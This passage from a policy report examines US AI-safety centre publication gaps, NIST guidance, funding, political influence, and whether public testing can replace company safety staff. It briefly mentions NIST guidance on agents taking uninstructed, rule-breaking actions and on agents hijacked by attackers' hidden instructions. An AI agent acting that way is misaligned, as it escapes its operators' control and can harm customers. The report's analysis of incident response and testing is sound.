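A week after the June order, the Journal reported that officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while the government implemented the order. On 8 November, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* said the centre had stopped publishing its research. But the centre published several things between those two reports and one more after the second.

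| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 May | CAISI publishes its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| By 9 June | Officials tell CAISI to stop publishing model assessments |
| 17 July | CAISI publishes its report on GLM-5.2 |
| 23 July | CAISI and UK AISI publish their report on Kimi K3 |
| 17 September | CAISI publishes its report on GLM-5.3 |
| 16 October | CAISSI and two security agencies publish guidance on incidents |
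| 28 October | Scale AI publishes DualChem, which it built with CAISSI |
| 8 November | AP reports that the centre has stopped publishing its research |
| 24 November | CAISSI publishes its draft on uplift studies |

The halt in assessments therefore lasted about five and a half weeks, counting from the Journal's report. CAISI kept testing during that time, and began and finished its work on GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released a week after the Journal's report. The publication dates alone do not show a halt, because the 77 days between CAISI's reports on V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 were close to the 73 days between its first two reports and much shorter than the 140 days between the next two.

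The government does not seem to have publicly explained why the reports resumed. Officials may have made an exception for Chinese models, which are the subject of all three later reports and which the Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate. The two July reports came out before the testing framework was finished, which is consistent with an exception. Officials may instead have lifted the instruction altogether. On 26 June, Budd had asked them to let CAISI publish as much as possible, citing its work on DeepSeek as a reason, but there is no evidence that his letter led to the change.

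A narrower halt began earlier. Khanna complained in August that the centre had stopped publishing findings on how far Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's positions, although the Action Plan calls for them. The CAISI report on V4 Pro, published five weeks before the June instruction, already lacked these findings, so the instruction can't be the original cause. Their absence matters little to an application developer unless its product answers questions about Chinese politics.

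AP wrote that Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. It may have been referring to Khanna's letter, but that letter cites the Kimi K3 report from the previous month. AP's statement is too broad if it covers everything the centre produces, because the October guidance and the November draft are both public. It could be right about assessments of particular models. None appears to have come out since 17 September, even though Moonshot AI and DeepSeek both released new models in the autumn. But AP published its report only 52 days after that date, and the centre had left longer gaps between reports before anyone told it to stop.

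CAISI never published most of its findings. By May 2026, its 40 or more evaluations had produced three public reports on Chinese models. A small firm that wants to know how an American model did in government tests has to look in the developer's own documents, where it will find more about British tests than American ones. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that OpenAI's document on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI.

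### Guidance under a new vocabulary

NIST kept producing technical documents throughout these changes. On 19 August, with the centre under an acting head, it released a draft guide to using AI in cybersecurity reviews, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Drafts Guide for Using AI in Cyber Framework Assessments*. The incident guidance of 16 October is better evidence of continuity, because it followed from a workshop held in May, when Fall was still director. It sets out ten voluntary practices for companies whose agents take actions they weren't told to take during training or testing, and it draws on NIST's older guides to incidents and cybersecurity, as ExecutiveGov reports. In early November NIST set out plans for more work on incidents, including an update of its main incident guide, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

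On 29 September, while that work was under way, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The new term covers the same technologies, and Trump's science adviser had 60 days to propose a legal definition, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

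The order, printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, does not require agencies to alter documents they have already issued. NIST's web page *Super intelligence* (2017), which keeps its original date, had its new title within a day, but it still lists the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) under the old name. A contract that cites the AI RMF therefore still refers to an existing document.

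The terminology in new documents can take time to learn. The October guidance defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break its operator's rules. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, actions that result from an attacker's hidden instructions don't count, because the agent was instructed to take them. A firm that records hijacked agents and agents that break rules without being instructed to as "AI incidents" would need to separate the two to follow the guidance. An employee who monitors NIST's website for the words "artificial intelligence" might have missed the draft announced on 24 November, which has "SI-Driven Uplift" in its title.

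### A small budget

Figures from AP and Transformer both put the British institute's budget at between $80 million and $90 million. AP gives CAISI $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget. Transformer says the British institute gets almost six times as much as CAISI, because it also counts half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, which brings the American total to about $15 million this year. The British institute also has more than three times the staff.

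Members of both parties in Congress want the centre to continue. MeriTalk reported in May that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, planned a bill to make its work permanent. The *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) asks for money for NIST and CAISI partly because they help carry out the President's Action Plan. According to Transformer, a House bill called the AI Security and Innovation Act would write the centre into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most the appropriations committee's ceiling then allowed. A draft of Obernolte's larger bill would authorise $100 million, but most Democrats would not accept its clause overriding state AI laws, which made the bill very unlikely to pass in the current Congress.

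Establishing the centre in law would make it harder for a president to abolish, but officials could still leave the director's post empty or delay a report. Firms that use the centre's reports would benefit more from a clause requiring it to publish each assessment within, say, 30 days, or to state publicly that it had withheld one. Dangerous details could still go in a classified annex.

### Close to the White House

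Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics quoted by AP fear that officials could alter or soften the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, an American legal institute, also worries that treating model safety as a national security issue leads to secrecy and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The risks that most small application developers deal with are in those three areas.

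Others argue that staff who are closer to the President could get more attention and perhaps more money. This argument has some merit, because CAISI's formal independence did not bring it much authority when the administration restricted access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in the summer of 2026. CAISI seems to have tested at least one of the models a few days earlier, but Transformer concludes that its results had little influence on the decision.

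The British institute is also close to its government's leadership. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is the prime minister's adviser on AI, and Transformer credits the institute with more influence across government than CAISI has. It went through its own political change in February 2025, when ministers replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name. They said it would concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks and weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Inspect, which the institute had released nine months earlier, remained free and kept growing. Since the change, developers worried about discrimination have had less reason to expect help from the institute.

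There is no public evidence that anyone in Washington has changed a test score. The documented interference concerns who runs the centre, what it may publish and when. That is still serious, because a government can mislead readers by releasing only the results it likes. CAISI's joint report with UK AISI offers some protection against this, since a second government holds the same results and could object if the published version were wrong. Small firms will benefit if closeness to the White House brings the centre money and it keeps publishing, but there is no sign of the money so far.

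### What a small firm can do

Suppose NIST publishes its revised AI RMF next spring, and the twelve-person chatbot firm has organised its records under the current headings. An employee might spend three hours comparing the two versions, five moving records to the new headings and two updating the firm's standard answers to customers. At the $80 an hour assumed earlier, these ten hours would cost $800. The firm's 150 test questions about shop policies would not change.

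A missing assessment could cost more. Suppose another firm plans an email assistant and has been relying on CAISI's hijacking tests to choose between open-weight models. If CAISI publishes no report on the next model, the firm has to write its own attacks. Twenty-five hours of that work would cost $2,000, and the test would be weaker than CAISI's because the firm has no automated system for generating attacks. A firm is therefore safer if it treats government reports as a bonus and budgets for its own test from the start.

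Documents are easier to protect from political change. The firm should download the version it uses and put the exact title and date in its contracts, for example "AI RMF 1.0, January 2023". Otherwise a customer may later claim that the contract meant a newer text. The firm should also organise its records by what its product could do wrong, and put NIST's headings in a separate column that the firm can replace.

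An international standard is more stable than federal guidance because no single government can withdraw it. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the obvious candidate. It sets out how an organisation should manage its AI systems, but it doesn't supply test questions. A firm has to buy the text, and an outside certificate costs far more. NIST is drafting text on testing and documentation that it plans to give to standards bodies. If they adopt it, a later administration could not rewrite it alone.

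State law can keep a federal document useful after federal officials lose interest in it, as the Texas defence does for the generative AI profile. But a firm that wants that defence has to keep up with NIST's revisions, whether or not it agrees with them. Congress could also override state laws, as the draft of Obernolte's bill would have done.

Washington can also cut off foreign firms' access to the model itself. In 2026 the administration made Anthropic suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. Five Democratic senators warned that such sudden decisions encourage companies to switch to Chinese open-weight models. A developer in Jakarta that builds on an American model would be wise to test how a second model handles harmful requests before it has to switch in a hurry.

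Open code is the hardest form of help for a government to withdraw. Inspect could outlive its British funding, though someone else would have to pay the engineers who maintain it. The American centre has also released code. In January 2025, the month Trump revoked Biden's order, it published its first hijacking experiments and an improved version of the testing software. A firm that saved a copy of the software can run it under any administration, but will have to add newer attacks itself.

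## Can public tools and testing replace a company's own safety staff?

A firm with a copy of Inspect still needs somebody to use it. An engineer with a few hours a week can do this for a firm that sells a simple chatbot to shops. But a company about to publish the weights of a powerful model needs its own safety staff, and no public service comes close to replacing them.

### The work of a safety team

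Testing is only one part of a safety team's work. The team first has to work out how the model could cause harm, and after testing it has to find out why the model failed and fix it. The table splits this work into eight tasks.

| Task | What public help supplies | What the company still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Work out possible harms | NIST's list of twelve risks, Singapore's Starter Kits | Know its own product and customers, and notice risks the lists omit |
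| Design tests | More than 200 ready-made tests, guides to method | Write questions about its own product, find experts for dangerous subjects |
| Run tests | Inspect and Moonshot do most of the work | Set up the model and its tools correctly |
| Interpret results | Inspect Scout, free statistical software, outside testers in Singapore | Read replies, judge how serious they are, trace the cause |
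| Change the model or its safeguards | General advice, sometimes a tester's suggestions | Make the repair and test again |
| Decide on release | Advice on setting a threshold, test results for some models | Set the threshold and keep to it |
| Watch the product in use | NIST AI 800-4, Scout for reading logs | Keep the logs and read some every month |
| Respond to incidents | NIST's voluntary guidance | Have someone on duty who can switch the product off |

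Public software has already replaced most of the work of running a test. The five-person security firm spent 21 hours on its refusal test, but only six of those installing Inspect, getting the models to run and doing a trial. It spent the other 15 choosing requests, reading replies and correcting mistakes, and easier installation would not shorten that work. Further help would have to come from people who can share it.

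### Why a small firm might manage without safety staff

Every company that tests models needs much the same software, so it makes little sense for each to write its own. AISI spent two years building its testing systems and published them partly because each team that attempted serious evaluation had been starting from scratch. If a basic version takes one engineer three months at $80 an hour, it costs about $38,000, and a hundred firms each building their own would spend $3.8 million.

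Specialists are harder to share than software, but it is even harder for a small firm to hire them. A government could employ a biologist who can recognise dangerous answers and knows how language models fail, and that person could examine dozens of models a year. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that ten thousand less expert evaluators cannot replace a hundred highly expert ones, because the less expert evaluators mostly write easy and medium questions. The paper does not measure this, and its argument concerns questions hard enough to challenge frontier models. If the argument is right, though, thousands of small companies cannot each have a good specialist.

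Many application developers may not need their own safety staff. Someone who wants help with a weapon gains little by asking a shop's chatbot when the same model is available elsewhere. The model's supplier, or a government, can test it for dangerous abilities once for everyone who builds on it. The application developer can then concentrate on faults in its own product, which its staff know better than any outsider.

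Without public help, a small firm would often do very little safety work. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of how companies handle concerns such as fairness, privacy and safety. More than 120 mentioned that companies gave this work a lower priority than other AI development. Start-ups found it harder than large technology companies did to get support for this work, mainly because they were trying to survive. In the 17 interviews for *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech* (Hopkins and Booth, 2021), people described similar pressures and said they had no in-house researchers to ask.

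Free tools have made some difference. Deng and colleagues report that before 2022, few practitioners knew of the open-source toolkits for checking fairness or explaining a model's output. Studies since 2023 describe people using these tools and adapting them to their own work, and practitioners say the tools made it easier to start. A firm will usually learn more from running a free test imperfectly than from not testing at all.

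### Finding the cause of a fault

A company can have test results and still not know what to change. In *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who build products on language models, mostly models that other companies had trained. Seventeen had trouble turning test results into improvements.

In one case, a young woman who tried a chatbot found it patronising, which the team had not noticed. The team accepted her criticism but could not tell whether to change the chatbot's instructions, its persona or the length of its replies. Another participant described getting a score of 4.6 out of ten without knowing whether the cause was the model, the wording of the prompt, the document search or a combination of them.

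A larger staff does not always solve this problem. All but two of the 19 participants had it, including at least five of the seven who worked at organisations with more than 500 people. One of them asked colleagues whether they would withdraw the product if it scored badly, and nobody answered.

Another participant's team lists what must not happen, turns each item into a requirement and ties every test to particular requirements, so a failed test shows which requirement the product did not meet. A small firm could copy this method. The shop chatbot firm could test separately whether the search step finds the current returns policy and whether the model reads it correctly. If most of the wrong answers came with last year's policy attached, the firm would know to repair the search rather than the model.

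INESIA's advice to settle first which decision a test will inform would also help, but someone inside the firm needs the authority to make that decision. All 19 interviewees were volunteers recruited through professional networks, social media and conferences, so the true share of companies with this problem may be higher or lower than 17 in 19. The interviews also took place in early 2025, before some of the current tools existed. Newer software can speed up the search for a cause, but someone still has to know the product well enough to guess where to look.

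### What inexperienced testers miss

People without training can draw the wrong conclusion from a working tool. One study in the review by Deng and colleagues found that data scientists trusted charts they did not fully understand and explained away suspicious behaviour by the model. In another, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without knowing what the measures meant, then tried to use the results to show that their model was fair. The 161 studies in the review cover older kinds of responsible AI work, and only nine included participants from Asia. They show that misreading a tool is common, but they do not measure how often small developers do so when testing for severe risk.

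*Logarithmic Scores, Power-Law Discoveries* (2026) makes a more direct comparison, using a simulation. AI agents played expert, intermediate and novice evaluators and held conversations with the systems under test. The simulated experts found 114 kinds of problem and the novices 60. About half of each group's findings were serious, so the experts' advantage was the wider range of problems they found.

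The average scores hardly showed this difference. The experts gave 0.81 and the novices 0.84, so a company that looked only at the average would not have noticed how much its testers were missing. But the evaluators were models playing people, and real novices might do better or worse. An experiment with human testers, all examining the same model, would be worth government funding because it would show which tasks a small firm can safely give to an ordinary engineer.

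Testers' skill also affects how capable a model appears. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites METR's 2024 finding that, on certain agent tasks, changing how testers equipped and prompted a model affected its performance much more than changing the model version.

### When a pass becomes a reason to stop looking

A public test can make products less safe if companies treat a pass as permission to drop their own checks. Suppose 100 firms each launch a product, and 20 of the products have a serious fault. A firm's own checks find a fault half the time, a public test finds it 60% of the time, and firms repair every fault they find. (All these figures are invented.)

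If the firms use only their own checks, ten faulty products reach customers. If they use only the public test, eight do. If they use both, and faults that escape one are no more likely to escape the other, four do. A better public test is therefore a poor reason for a firm to abandon its own checks. In practice, faults that escape one are probably more likely to escape the other, so the number would be somewhat higher than four.

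Passing a test is even weaker evidence when the product will face different conditions. For example, a chatbot that refuses 200 harmful requests may still give customers a false returns policy. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is difficult to be sure results mean much outside the test's settings.

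The developer also has to decide what to do with the test results. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described to NPR a cycle of testing, repair and retesting before the developer decides whether to release a model. A government could forbid a release by law, but a developer has other options, such as adding a filter, waiting a month or starting with a few trusted customers. Choosing between them requires knowing how well each would work on that model and what it would cost, which outside testers rarely know.

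### Evidence from workplace safety

Governments have long helped small employers with workplace safety in ways that resemble some of the AI programmes. Many workplaces have no safety specialist, so public inspectors visit them, and some governments also run workshops or give advice. Researchers have measured the effects of this work far better than those of AI safety tools.

Inspections seem to prevent injuries. *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026) combined studies from several wealthy countries and found that inspected workplaces had a 25% lower risk of injury than others (95% interval 3% to 43%). Many of the studies were observational, so other differences between the workplaces may explain part of the effect.

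*Do regulatory tools instigate measures to prevent work-related psychosocial and ergonomic risk* (Johannessen, Knardahl and colleagues, 2022) describes a randomised trial in Norway that compared inspections with guidance. Researchers assigned municipalities to have their home-care services inspected, to attend a half-day workshop led by inspectors, or to receive neither. They then asked managers whether they had taken or planned any measures to improve working conditions.

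| What the service received | Managers who answered | Had taken or planned measures |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | 36 | 97% |
| Workshop | 36 | 78% |
| Neither | 52 | 81% |

Managers and employee representatives rated the workshops almost as useful as the inspections (3.9 out of five, compared with 4.1). But managers who had attended a workshop were no more likely to report measures than managers who had received nothing. Developers' praise for an AI safety guide in a survey would therefore be weak evidence that the guide changes their products.

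Unlike the workshop leaders, the inspectors could order municipalities to fix problems. They found breaches of the rules in 28 of the 29 municipalities they inspected and issued at least one order in each of the 28. NIST's guides and Singapore's voluntary tests are more like the workshops, because nobody orders a company to fix the problems it finds. China's regulator can order fixes, but the tests it requires mostly concern content.

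This trial alone does not show that guidance is useless. It included so few managers that it could have missed a benefit of up to about 14 percentage points. The managers also reported their own conduct, and might have exaggerated after an inspector's visit. *Occupational health and safety regulatory interventions to improve the work environment*, a map of the evidence in this field, lists 12 studies of information, guidance and consulting, compared with 21 of inspection.

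Even the inspections in Norway did not clearly improve workers' health. In *Effects of the Labor Inspection Authority's regulatory tools on physician-certified sick leave*, Garshol, Knardahl and colleagues (2024) followed employees in the same trial and found no significant effect of inspections or workshops on sick leave or health. Only 42% of employees took part, and the COVID-19 pandemic began during the study, so it could have missed a modest effect. The result is still a reason not to treat the number of safety measures as evidence that fewer people come to harm.

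Specific advice after a visit may work better than a general workshop. In *Results of the 2019 Survey of Engineered Nanomaterial Occupational Health and Safety*, five of the six companies that had received advice on handling nanomaterials (particles too small to see) said they had followed all of it. Six companies are far too few for a reliable rate, and companies that ask for advice are probably the most willing to take it. But the result fits the experience of Changi General Hospital, whose tester could suggest changes because it had examined the hospital's own application.

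Public help is harder to provide for AI than for workplace safety. A workplace inspector can usually see a missing guardrail and knows the rule that requires it, while experts still disagree about how to measure many severe AI risks. The inspector can also return next month, but a second visit to an AI developer can't undo the release of a model's weights.

### Which developers need their own staff?

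**Application developers** can rely most on public help. The twelve-person chatbot firm needs an employee who is responsible for the chatbot's safety, with about 120 hours for the work in the first year and the authority to switch the chatbot off. It does not need a researcher who studies dangerous abilities, provided it builds on a model that someone competent has tested and gives the chatbot little access to other systems. Public help is still incomplete even for these developers. Stevie Bergman of CAISI told GovCIO Media in 2026 that the centre still had to work out how to equip companies to judge which AI system suits their purpose.

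The firm would need more help if the chatbot became an agent that could issue refunds and change customers' accounts. It could hire a tester before making that change and repeat the hijacking tests itself afterwards. A company whose product advises patients or distressed children needs a professional from the relevant field throughout, even if the underlying model is safe.

**Fine-tuners** can use public software for nearly all the mechanical work, but because they have changed the model, tests of the original no longer show whether their version is safe. They need at least one person who can compare the two versions, identify which training records caused a problem and retrain the model. The security firm's own engineers could do that. To test for attacks those engineers don't know about, the firm could bring in a specialist for a week or two before each major release.

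Some fine-tuners need much more. A company that trains a model on detailed biological research, or deliberately removes its refusals, may create a danger that nobody tested for in the original model. If it also publishes the weights, it should meet the same standard as the company that built the original.

**Makers of capable open-weight models** cannot replace their safety staff with any public offering described so far. CAISI usually publishes its results about a month after a launch, and its private tests have no public application process. Even if a government tested every such model before release, the developer would still need people who could understand the findings and fix the model within days. The developer also has to predict misuse before training and protect the weights from theft until it decides whether to publish them.

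A company with Z.ai's revenue can afford such a team. A university group that trains a very small model, like the Danish project Mimir, has much less to test and may need only a brief outside check. The harder case is a company of 20 people whose model turns out to be nearly as good at hacking as frontier models. If it can't pay for the necessary tests, it can still offer the model through its own website and postpone publishing the weights.

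### Sharing testers and staff

Outside testers can fill part of the gap between a free tool and a permanent employee. Singapore accredits some, and California is taking similar steps. In September 2026 its governor signed one law setting standards for "independent verification organizations" and another creating a registry of evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). A registry would at least give small firms a list of evaluators to start from.

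The United States tried something similar in February 2025, when its AI Safety Institute (later CAISI) chose Scale AI as the first outside evaluator authorised to test models on its behalf, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. Developers of any size could have a model tested and choose whether to share the results with the government. But Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI* listed maths, reasoning and coding as likely subjects for the tests, and these mostly concern ability in ordinary tasks. It is unclear how many small developers have used the arrangement.

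Paying a tester creates a conflict of interest. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out that many testing organisations are small and depend on the AI companies they assess. A tester with 50 small customers can afford to lose one by giving it bad news, but a tester with three frontier developers as customers may not be able to. Small customers could still put pressure on testers if they all looked for the most lenient one. Some countries may also have few testers to choose from because assurance is developing mainly in advanced economies, a problem that Partnership on AI's *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* plans to examine.

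Companies could also share an employee. Suppose ten application developers jointly hire a safety specialist who costs $180,000 a year and works 1,800 hours. Each would pay $18,000 for 180 hours, which is more time than the chatbot firm's whole plan requires.

A specialist shared by ten companies would see the same faults at several of them and get faster at finding them. But competitors might not want to show one person their failures, and the specialist would be least available when every company needs help at once, such as when an update breaks the safeguards of a model that all ten products use. Each company therefore still needs an employee who can shut its product down.

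A shared collection of advice would be cheaper. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks a public hub for AI security resources as the most cost-effective of its proposals. The hub would have a short "Start here" section for software developers who are not security experts, covering common failures, basic checks and safe ways to build. Small firms would not have to sort through dozens of guides, but the Norwegian workshops suggest that advice alone may not change much.

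### The proposed clearing house

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes the most ambitious arrangement, a federal clearing house that would accredit auditing firms, oversee them and assign them to audits. Companies that opted in would pay fees to support the system, including new auditing firms. Because a developer would no longer choose its own auditor, the auditor would have less reason to please it.

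Assigning auditors would also help a small firm that cannot tell a good tester from a bad one. The memo somewhat overstates the current problem when it says that safety claims rely entirely on tests by the company or by vendors it selects. CAISI has tested several Chinese models without being chosen by their developers, and it often criticized the models severely. But an American application developer has no equivalent way to get its own product tested independently.

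One weakness is that joining would be voluntary, so a developer that is cutting corners could stay out unless customers, insurers or the law demanded an audit. The clearing house would also face political pressure. The Federation of American Scientists wants private auditors to do the testing partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. But its clearing house would itself be federal, and a White House that told CAISI to stop publishing assessments could try to influence which auditors get accredited.

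The fees matter most for small developers. Suppose 20 large companies each paid $2 million a year and the clearing house reserved a tenth of the money for small firms. At $18,000 per test, the price assumed earlier for Asenion's 120 hours with impress.ai, the reserved $4 million would pay for about 220 tests a year, seven times the number of applications Singapore's programme had supported by May 2026. It would also be enough to test a randomly chosen half of the applicants this year and the other half next year, and then compare how many in each group had repaired a serious fault.
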